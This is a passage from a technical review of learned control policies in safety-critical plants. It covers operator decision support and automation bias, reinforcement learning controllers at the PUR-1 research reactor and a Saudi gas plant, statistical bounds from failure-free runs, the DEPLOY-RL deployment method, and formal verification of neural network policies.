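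| 1, response time | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction time | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| 2, response time | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| 3, reaction time | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| 3, response time | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The supported group reacted much faster in the first two scenarios. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had modelled only part of the process for this scenario, because modelling all of it was not feasible.

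Faster reactions did not clearly lead to better outcomes for the plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* and found that the two groups recovered the plant nearly equally often. The consequences, which could include a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were also nearly equal in severity.

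Situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next, was lower with support. The researchers asked participants questions about monitoring, planning and intervention during each scenario, and the supported group scored significantly lower overall and on monitoring and intervention. When participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. The self-ratings are probably less reliable, because people who have lost track of a situation may not know it. Eye-tracking showed that supported participants looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, which may explain their lower scores.

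The abstract of the second paper claims that situation awareness increased, but its results and discussion describe a decrease.

The evidence on workload is also weaker than the abstracts suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the system can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall index from a standard NASA questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six scales in the index, only frustration was significantly lower with support (p = 0.02). If the six scales were independent and support had no effect, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The supported group also had a lower heart rate, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.09.

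### What the learned agent added

The trial compared the whole system with no system. No group had the influence diagram without the agent, so the results cannot show whether an exact value such as 5.6 helped more than the range from 4 to 7.

The reported times suggest that most of the benefit did not come from the agent. In the first two scenarios, the largest improvement was in reaction time, which ends when the participant takes the first step. The diagram recommends that step, and the agent can help only afterwards, when the participant needs a value. The time spent after the first step, calculated as average response time minus average reaction time, rose from 63 seconds without support to 152 with it in the first scenario. It hardly changed in the second, from 95 to 91, and fell from 598 to 563 in the third.

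The exact values may still have been useful. Participants who started earlier may have had less reason to hurry, and faster adjustments are not necessarily more accurate. Abbas and colleagues found that the supported group followed the operating instructions more accurately, but a diagram that recommended 5.5, the middle of its range, might have had the same effect.

Early warning could account for much of the faster reaction. The suggestion box could show one group the cause of a developing failure before the alarm sounded, while the other group got no such warning. An earlier alarm without any advice might have produced part of the improvement.

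Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students used a rule-based program to identify the right abnormal procedure for a nuclear plant. The program reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

Within the supported group, participants who followed the agent's values more closely recovered the plant faster and had better situation awareness. This is a correlation among at most 25 people, and attentive participants may have done better at everything. Still, the finding complicates the explanation Mietkiewicz and colleagues favour, that relying on the system lowers awareness.

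### When the advice is wrong

The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's suggestions as optimal and measured error as each participant's deviation from them, so a participant who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would get a worse score.

An assessment that counts the operator as a safeguard needs an estimate of the share of wrong suggestions that operators catch, and this figure is missing. Suppose the system gives wrong advice in one emergency out of 50. If operators catch 90% of it, they follow wrong advice in one emergency out of 500. If they catch half, they follow it in one out of 100. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an AI agent for procedure support, argues that existing methods for estimating human error do not adequately cover the risks of digital control rooms.

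People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Medical experiments give some idea of the possible harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged tissue samples on their own and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher.

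Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60% in a patient-monitoring experiment. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when participants also saw data that contradicted them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using decision support mainly when operators have too little time for the ordinary procedures, but wrong advice may also do the most damage in those situations.

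Licensed operators might resist bad advice better than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. They examined the theory that more automation improves routine performance but makes people cope worse when it fails, and concluded that this trade-off did not apply to such complex work. Other researchers have questioned the conclusion, partly because the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. The experiment also used automated procedures, which can stop working visibly, whereas a learned adviser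 can give a wrong value that looks as plausible as a right one.

Abbas and colleagues propose an extension that would use the control room's records to predict when an operator is about to fail. The system could then offer to take over, but would do so only if the operator agreed. The operator would formally remain in charge, but would have to decide whether to accept the offer when least able to judge it.

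*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows how researchers could test people's responses to wrong advice. In simulated medical emergencies, each participant received nine correct recommendations and three deliberately wrong ones. The researchers placed the errors in borderline cases so that they would look like mistakes a real system might make. A trial in the formaldehyde plant could similarly show some participants a value of 4.1 when the tank needs 5.6. The range check would accept 4.1, so only the operator could catch the error.

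## Operating plants and the statistics of failure-free running

On a few real installations, a learned policy now controls the equipment directly instead of advising a person who then acts. The Darmstadt heating network ran this way for three days, and the EXL-50U fusion device for more than ten plasma discharges. The examples from fission and the gas industry are newer or larger, but their developers have published less about them.

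### A research reactor at Purdue

PUR-1 is a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, used mainly for teaching and as a source of neutrons and gamma rays. It has three control rods, and its pool water cools it by natural circulation. According to the Campus Alert Archive, its licensed maximum in 2020 was 12 kilowatts of heat, about as much as five electric kettles produce.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test in two stages. An ordinary automatic control loop first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system calculated movements for one auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor in Indiana over DeepLynx, a data platform that also linked to a Microsoft cloud site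 in Virginia. The aim was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand during the adjustments.

The learned model was therefore part of a regulator. The release mentions no start-up, large change of power or fault. It gives no power range, duration or measurements, so readers cannot tell how steady the power was or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop before it. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model as the part that simulates the reactor. The laboratory says the model runs within the simulation, which fits better with what reinforcement learning normally does.

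*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives more technical detail. A digital twin is a simulation updated with live measurements to match the real plant. This one can control a motor that raises and lowers a rod in the reactor pool. The rod is made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container and is probably the auxiliary rod of the Idaho test, since both projects use PUR-1's twin and DeepLynx. The paper lists reinforcement learning among the methods for driving the rod, but shows results only for PID and model predictive control.

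The rod belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and the twin's commands go only to the rig. If the Idaho team used this arrangement, a bad command could have moved the auxiliary rod to the wrong place, but it could not have withdrawn the three ordinary rods or changed a shutdown limit. The rod changes the chain reaction only slightly. Theos and colleagues measured these changes by moving the rod a little at a time while an operator compensated for each movement.

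A controller several states away can regulate a reactor only because the chain reaction responds slowly to small disturbances. Most neutrons appear at once when an atom splits, but a few come later, from the decay of fission products. Let k be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one, and β the share that arrive late. The late neutrons set the pace as long as

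k − 1 < β

For PUR-1, β is about 0.0075. The decay rates that Theos and colleagues list give an average delay of about 11 seconds. The twin updates once a second. In a separate test, encrypting and sending the reactor's signals took about 0.39 seconds, which would leave about 0.61 seconds for calculation.

Idaho National Laboratory emphasizes that the reactor's own safety systems could still override the controller. That safeguard depends on accurate instruments. Between October 2019 and September 2020, PUR-1 exceeded its licensed power several times because of calibration errors. The excess stayed well below the level that could damage the fuel, but a protection system that underestimates the power will act too late, regardless of what controls the rods.

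Purdue is also working on autonomous control without reinforcement learning. In March, Chatzidakis (2026) presented a design for the same reactor in which fixed rules narrow the choice of actions and a neural network forecasts the effect of each remaining one. A scoring system then discards any action forecast to exceed a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. If the forecast is wrong, the system could keep an unsafe action or discard a safe one.

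### From a distillation column to a gas plant

Industrial use started in the chemical industry. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously set the column's valves by hand because the usual automatic controllers could not run it. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm keeps each change to the policy small, as proximal policy optimization does.

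In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several agents based on this algorithm were controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The plant washes the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb both. Steam then heats the used solution to drive out the acid gases, and pumps return it for reuse. The agents work through the plant's existing control system.

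Yokogawa reports savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. These savings are plausible because an operator who sets the amine flow by hand has to leave a margin for a hot afternoon or a change in the incoming gas, whereas a controller that adjusts the flow continuously can stay closer to the required flow. But these are the supplier's own figures, and the size of the saving depends on how large the old margin was. A smaller margin also leaves less time to react if the hydrogen sulphide suddenly rises.

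None of these projects relied on a learned policy to identify faults or protect the plant, as far as the companies and laboratories have described them. The policies regulated a process or made it cheaper to run. PUR-1's twin does include diagnostic software, but it uses other methods. One compares each new measurement with a forecast and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. Theos and colleagues give the example of a threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. With one check a second, that would mean about 180 false alarms an hour on a healthy reactor, so the software needs an extra margin or has to count alarms over a longer period.

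### What a run without failures proves

Thirty-five days without trouble is good news, but it supports a weaker conclusion than one might expect. Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

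Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, because if the true probability were higher, a failure-free record of that length would occur less than one time in 20.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
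|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

A policy has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials meets a target of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%.

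By this formula, ten successful plasma discharges on real equipment rule out only failure probabilities above 26%. For continuous running, the upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the length of the run. Thirty-five days without a failure are therefore compatible with one failure every 12 days on average, and a year without a failure is compatible with three a year. The engineers know much more about the process than the length of the run, so they have reason to expect the Yokogawa controller to fail less often, but the failure-free run alone cannot rule out such a rate.

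The number of trials is also easy to overstate. A day contains 1,440 minutes, but a plant that is steady at noon will probably still be steady a minute later, so a day provides far fewer than 1,440 independent trials. The same problem arises if a tester runs 30 nearly identical versions of each of 100 different situations. The total is 3,000 runs, but the bound may be closer to the one for 100 trials, which is about 3%.

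Trials must also represent the conditions in service. Suppose 2% of those conditions never occur in the tests. Even if the tests show a failure probability below one in 1,000 for the other 98%, the policy could fail every time in the missing conditions. The upper bound on its overall failure probability would then be about 2.1%, and more trials of the same kind would barely lower it.

### Rare demands

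Emergencies are usually among the missing conditions. Suppose a certain emergency occurs once a year on average and a policy mishandles it every time. The policy still has a 91% chance of running for 35 days without a failure, because the emergency will probably not happen in that period. Its chance of running for a year without a failure is 37%.

Engineers measure a rarely used safety function by its probability of failure on demand, and the safety integrity levels for such functions are ranges of this probability. Each demand on the function counts as one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned policy fails in fewer than one emergency in 100 takes 299 emergencies without a failure. A single plant with one emergency a year would need about 300 years to collect this evidence. A hundred identical plants with the same policy could collect it in about three years, if their emergencies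 were independent and similar enough to pool.

Operators can create minor demands on purpose, for example by switching off a pump during a planned test, but they cannot produce 299 losses of coolant this way.

### When the count starts again

The bound applies only to the exact policy tested in the trials. Retraining changes the network's weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which of the old results still hold. A small update might leave every decision the same or reverse one that matters. The cautious course is to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero after each update. A policy that keeps learning in service, like the gas dispatching agent of Guo and colleagues, therefore never builds up a record.

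Retraining a policy until it passes weakens the evidence even more. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trials. Any one version has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. If the team reports only that version's clean record, its 95% bound is invalid. The team would have to report all the attempts, or choose a version first and then test it on new trials.

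A simulator makes thousands of trials possible, but they can take a long time. In Lee and Kim's work, the rise to full power took 7 hours and 43 minutes of plant time, and the simulator runs reliably at only about twice real time. At that speed, ten copies of the simulator would take about 48 days to complete 2,995 such runs, and every retrained version would need another 48 days. The runs needed for a bound of one in 10,000 would take the ten copies 16 months.

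The result would then hold for the simulator. If d is the largest difference between the probability that the simulator gives to any possible event and the probability of the same event at the plant, then

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

More simulated trials reduce the bound on p_sim but do not change d. If d is 1%, the bound for the real plant is 1.1% after 3,000 clean runs and about 1.01% after 30,000, so the extra 27,000 runs lower it by only about 0.09 percentage points. In practice nobody knows d, because most of the events that would reveal it have not happened.

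Even at PUR-1, a small, well-instrumented reactor with live data, the twin's predictions differed from the measured power by an average of 9.2% over two cycles of raising and lowering the power. Theos and colleagues mainly suspect errors in the measured effect of the control rods, along with errors that built up from one model to the next. The 9.2% is not a value of d, and many such errors would be harmless to a controller that keeps checking the real power. The auxiliary rod's ultrasonic position sensor also gave false readings because it picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the team had to filter the signal and move the sensor. Training on clean simulated positions would not have exposed a policy to these false readings before it ran on the reactor.

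### Deciding whether to deploy

Most random trials test conditions that any decent policy can handle. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the boundary between success and failure. An operator first writes a "deployment contract", which specifies the range of conditions the policy must handle, how likely each is and how often the policy may fail. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions are normal and 30% are stressful, with sensor noise, delays or other disturbances. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of all conditions.

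A failure here is a low score, which need not mean an accident. The score is

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t)

where v is the rate at which the policy violates the plant's limits, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and t is the recovery time as a share of the run. The policy fails under a given condition if f is below 0.8. A policy with a violation rate of 20% loses only 0.1 for it, so it can still pass if the other two terms are small. An operator of a reactor or a high-pressure gas line would want a stricter definition.

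The program starts with 50 simulations. From these a statistical model estimates, for each untested condition x, the score μ(x) and the uncertainty σ(x) of that estimate. The next simulation goes where the following sum is highest:

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

In this formula β and γ are adjustable weights, and β is unrelated to the reactor's delayed neutrons. The first term favours conditions close to the boundary and the second favours uncertain ones. The third favours conditions that are common in the contract, because a boundary the plant will never approach does not affect the decision. The search needed an average of 152 simulations per policy, compared with 280 and 320 for two other methods. An older boundary search without the third term needed 185, so most of the saving comes from searching near the boundary rather than from the third term.

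These samples deliberately overrepresent hard cases, so their failure rate would be higher than the failure probability in service. A small neural network instead converts the search results into a risk estimate r between 0 and 1. This network can be wrong too, so Jang and colleagues add a margin using conformal risk control, a family of methods that use a predictor's errors on past cases to limit how often decisions based on it are wrong.

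They take 500 other policies whose safety they have checked in fresh simulations. For each one, y is 1 if the policy is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the error is y − r, or zero if that is negative. Only underestimated risk therefore counts as an error. The program sorts the 500 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 451st as the margin q. It then decides as follows:

- deploy the policy if r + q is at most 0.05
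- refuse it if r is above 0.05
- abstain in all other cases, and leave the plant to a conventional controller

If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most 50 in 501, just under 10%. If the program deploys an unsafe policy, that policy's r was at most 0.05 − q, so its error is at least 0.95 + q, which is larger than q. The chance that the new policy is unsafe and the program deploys it is therefore also at most 10%.

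This bound limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed, but not the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. If the program deploys half of the candidates, up to 20% of the deployed policies could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If only 8% of the candidates were unsafe, deploying every candidate would satisfy the bound.

### The measured rate of wrong approvals

Jang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated processes. One is a paper mill with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, where the weight of the paper must stay within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 52 measurements, 12 controls and 21 possible disturbances. Unsafe policies made up 4.4% of those the method deployed. The following table compares this rate with some of the 14 baselines. The last column shows the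 share of policies that received a definite decision.

| Method | Deployed policies that were unsafe | Definite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Several networks that vote on the risk | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Adaptive search for failures | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Tests on a grid of conditions | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
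| Proximal policy optimization, no check | 29.4% | 97.2% |

The rate was 3.7% for the paper mill and 5.1% for the chemical plant. The researchers left the older boundary search out of their main comparison but included it in a second one, where they adjusted every method to the same share of definite decisions. There its rate was 7.2%, against 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

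The option to abstain contributed most. Without it, the rate of wrong approvals rose to 16.4%. But abstaining is only as safe as the controller that takes over. In these experiments, that controller was robust model predictive control with tighter limits. The table lists a rate of 11.2% for the ordinary version.

A zero-failure test can rule out a failure probability above 5% with 59 random conditions from the contract, provided the policy fails in none of them. Any unsafe policy would have less than a 5% chance of passing. This is a stronger guarantee than DEPLOY-RL's 10% bound, and it needs no other policies for calibration. However, the test rejects many good policies. One that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing, and one that fails 3% of the time, which is still within the contract, has only a 17% chance. DEPLOY-RL may well approve more of these, but the researchers do not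 report a comparison with this test. Their figure of 152 simulations also excludes those needed for calibration. They consider 500 conditions per policy enough for a reliable label, so calibrating with 500 policies takes 250,000 simulations before the first decision.

The 10% bound holds only if the network that estimates the risk stays fixed, the conditions used to label the policies are separate from those used in the search, and the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. Jang and colleagues produced their calibration policies by training from 28 random starting points for each of 18 combinations of settings. A plant operator would more likely train many policies, pick the one with the best simulated score and apply the bound to it. Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection among the things that break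 the assumption.

The contract must also describe the real plant accurately. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% difference they reached 19.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline when conditions matched the contract. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but it requires up-to-date information about the conditions. All of these tests, including those with a mismatch, were run in simulators. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it proposes actions that nobody carries out, before giving it control.

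## Mathematical proofs about a trained policy

Engineers can attempt a proof about a trained policy without changing it. A proof can cover every input in a range, including the infinitely many between those a series of tests would check.

### Proofs about a single decision

Step-wise verification aims to prove that a trained network f gives no output in a forbidden set Y for any input in a set X. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation, with a margin for noise, and Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score.

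An exact solver treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input x in X with f(x) in Y. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, which engineers can feed to the policy to see the mistake. If it establishes that no such input exists, this proves that the policy never makes that mistake for inputs in X.

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input, calculates a range for each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The resulting set, called an enclosure, contains every output the network can produce for the input set X and usually some that it cannot. The policy is safe for all of X if the enclosure does not overlap the set of unsafe outputs Y, and unsafe for all of X if the enclosure lies entirely inside Y. If the two partly overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

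### A network with two hidden neurons

Suppose a small policy operates a relief valve. Its inputs are x₁, how far the pressure is above normal, and x₂, how fast the pressure is changing, both scaled to convenient units. It has two hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The score for "open" is h₁ + h₂ and the score for "hold" is h₁. The policy takes the action with the higher score. Engineers want to prove that the policy always opens the valve when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1.

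The simplest form of bound propagation calculates a separate interval for each quantity. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and h₁ and h₂ have the same range. The score for "open" is then in [0.6, 1.4] and the score for "hold" in [0.3, 0.7]. These intervals overlap between 0.6 and 0.7, so the calculation does not rule out a higher score for "hold".

But "hold" can score 0.7 only if h₁ is 0.7, and "open" can score 0.6 only if h₁ is 0.3. The same neuron cannot have both values at once. It is better to bound the difference between the scores:

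(h₁ + h₂) − h₁ = h₂

This lies in [0.3, 0.7], so it is always positive and the policy chooses "open" for every input in the set. The network and inputs are unchanged, and only the method of calculating the bounds has improved. Modern tools get a similar improvement by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, which preserves much of the relationship between neurons.

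Linear functions fit less well when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive. If the engineers extend the range of x₁ down to 0, then z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The tightest straight line that stays above ReLU(z) over this range is 0.7(z + 0.1)/0.8. At z = 0, the line gives 0.0875, but the neuron outputs 0. In a deep network, such errors feed into the next layer and grow.

A program can remove the error by treating negative and positive z as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly linear in each. In the extended range, this reveals a real failure at x₁ = 0.05 and x₂ = −0.1, where h₂ is 0 and opening the valve scores 0.15, the same as the other action. The engineers then have to decide whether the policy is wrong or the valve need not open at such a low pressure.

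### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron whose input could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases a proof must cover. A network with two layers of 64 such neurons has 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Good tools can rule out most of them in large groups, but for some networks no known method avoids exponential growth.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as solving logic puzzles made of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A network can represent such a puzzle. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold, and a few extra neurons can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. A program that could always determine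 quickly whether a network can output 0 could therefore solve any of these puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

This result describes the worst case. A network trained to run a valve is unlikely to encode a difficult logic problem, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

### What the step-wise tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between step-wise tools. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds with search techniques from logic solvers. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, so its verdict that a network is safe is not a proof.

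The networks entered in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the tools did not necessarily prove anything about the largest. Most control policies are small. A policy with ten measurements as input, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three actions has about 5,000 parameters, fewer than the roughly 13,000 in each of the contest's aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A policy that takes images as input, like Lee and Kim's boron dilution agent, is harder to verify because X has far more dimensions.

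In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on learned policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The researchers consider step-wise tools the most mature, and only three of the methods in their main table are multi-step.

Verification tools can also have bugs. Engineers can test a counterexample by running it, but when a tool reports that a policy is safe, it usually provides no evidence. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, by Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, therefore recommends that the tools also produce a certificate. A second, much simpler program would check the certificate, and researchers could prove that this program is correct.

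### Following the policy over time

A policy can pass every step-wise check and still drift into danger, so multi-step verification joins the policy π to a model g of the plant:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, π(sₜ))

In reachability analysis, the program starts with a set R₀ of possible starting states. It calculates a set R₁ that contains every state the plant could be in after one decision, then calculates R₂ from R₁, and so on. If none of the sets up to R_T contains an unsafe state, the modelled plant is safe for T steps from every starting state in R₀. For a plant that changes continuously, the program must also enclose the states between decisions.

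The enclosures tend to widen for the same reason as in the valve example. Suppose a tank's level is off target by e, and the policy corrects it by u = 0.5e at each step. The next error is e − u = 0.5e, so the error halves each time. A program that tracks e and u as separate intervals starts with e in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], and computes that e − u lies in [−1.5, 1.5], because it ignores that u is always half of e. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the real error is within about ±0.001.

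Better tools preserve the connection between e and u. They still have to approximate the nonlinear parts of the network and the plant, and the excess from each step carries into the next. Splitting R₀ into smaller pieces gives tighter enclosures, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

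Checking requirements about the order of events takes more computation. For example, after a pump fails, the spare may have to start before a certain valve closes. To check this, the program has to track both the plant's state and which parts of the requirement the plant has already met, which can make the model exponentially larger.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, apply four multi-step tools to 12 systems with neural network controllers. The models have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the longest time horizon is 40 seconds. One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of 23 test cases from these systems, found real violations in seven and left two undecided.

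In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) calculated upper limits on the probability of failure for three policies trained by proximal policy optimization. The horizons they give are typically the longest they could check in three hours. The table below shows examples from both studies.

| Study and system | Hidden layers | State variables | Horizon | Result |
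|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues, robot avoiding an obstacle | 2 × 64 neurons | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | Proved |
| Sasaki and colleagues, quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 5 s, 50 decisions | Proved |
| Sasaki and colleagues, spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 s, 40 decisions | Undecided by CORA |
| Bacci and Parker, bouncing ball | 2 × 32 | 2 | 20 decisions | No failure possible |
| Bacci and Parker, car following another | 2 × 64 | 4 | 7 decisions | Failure probability at most 3.1% |
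| Bacci and Parker, inverted pendulum | 2 × 64 | 2 | 6 decisions | Failure probability at most 5.7% |

The docking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, must keep the spacecraft below a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the possible trajectories grew so wide, so quickly, that the tool could not decide whether the controller was safe. This result is not evidence that the controller fails.

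The way a policy is trained can make it easier to verify. The obstacle task has two controllers of the same size, both trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained on individual states, as is usual, and the other on sets of nearby states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first, but 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

In another test, a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds has to keep a pole balanced on a cart for ten seconds. CORA proved this only after the researchers reduced the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers about 2.6% of the original set of starting states.

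### The distance to a real plant

Nobody appears to have published a multi-step proof for a learned reactor controller. None of the 12 systems in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison is a reactor, a train or a process plant, although proofs for trains or chemical processes may exist outside such competitions. The proofs for the adaptive shield for a train on an unknown slope apply to the shield and do not show that the learned policy is safe without it.

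The length of the horizon may be a bigger obstacle than the number of variables. A simple reactor model that treats the core as a single point might have about a dozen variables, like the quadrotor model. They would include six groups of delayed neutrons, a few temperatures, iodine, xenon, power and the position of the control drums. But Tunkle and colleagues' long microreactor test lasted five and a half hours with one decision a second, or 19,800 decisions, compared with about 500 for the cart and pole. The model also has to cover both fast changes in power and the slow build-up of xenon.

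Policies with memory, like Lyu and Miyatake's train controller, are even harder to verify because a verifier must consider every internal state that a possible journey could produce. According to Marzari and colleagues, existing methods usually include states that no real history could produce, which can lead to false counterexamples.

### Probabilities instead of certainty

Probabilistic verification can take less computation because it does not have to rule out every failure. For a single decision, PT-LiRPA bounds the probability that an input from X leads to an unsafe action. But a low probability over X does not mean failures will be rare in operation. Suppose unsafe inputs make up 0.1% of X. With one decision a second and fresh random noise each time, the policy would choose an unsafe action about once every 17 minutes. If a sensor sticks at a value in the unsafe region, the policy could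 choose an unsafe action every second.

Other methods map the inputs for which the policy fails. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region, while a probabilistic method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use the RF-ProVe map to see where the policy needs more training, but blocking only the inputs on that map would leave almost a tenth of the unsafe region unblocked.

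Bacci and Parker's policies choose among actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Their program groups similar states into regions and finds the highest and lowest probability of each action within a region. From these it calculates an upper limit on the probability of reaching a failure state. The limit is mathematically certain for the model, but it may be far higher than the true probability. For one bouncing-ball policy and set of starting states, the limit was 63% with rectangular regions and 0% with eight-sided ones. For the car, the limit varied from 3.1% to 62% depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the program divided them.

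Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, avoid enclosing the states step by step. They train a policy together with a second function, V, that gives each state a number. V is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches its target or V rises above λ, each step must also reduce V on average. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most

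1/λ

A gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are never in the gambler's favour has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. In the same way, λ = 100 limits the probability of failure to 1%. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter limit. Barrier functions are similar certificates that can also be used to correct a policy's actions while it runs.

Such a certificate covers unlimited time, which test runs often cannot do. A system that has not reached its target after an hour might still reach it later, so no finite run can show that it never will. But the method requires a model of the system that includes the probabilities of random disturbances. The researchers tested it on an agent moving through nine simulated rooms.

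### What lies outside the proof

A multi-step proof applies only to the plant model, so no proof about the single-point microreactor simulator could rule out uneven power across a real core. One of the VNN-COMP tests is even further from the real system, because its designers replaced a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, to make verification easier.

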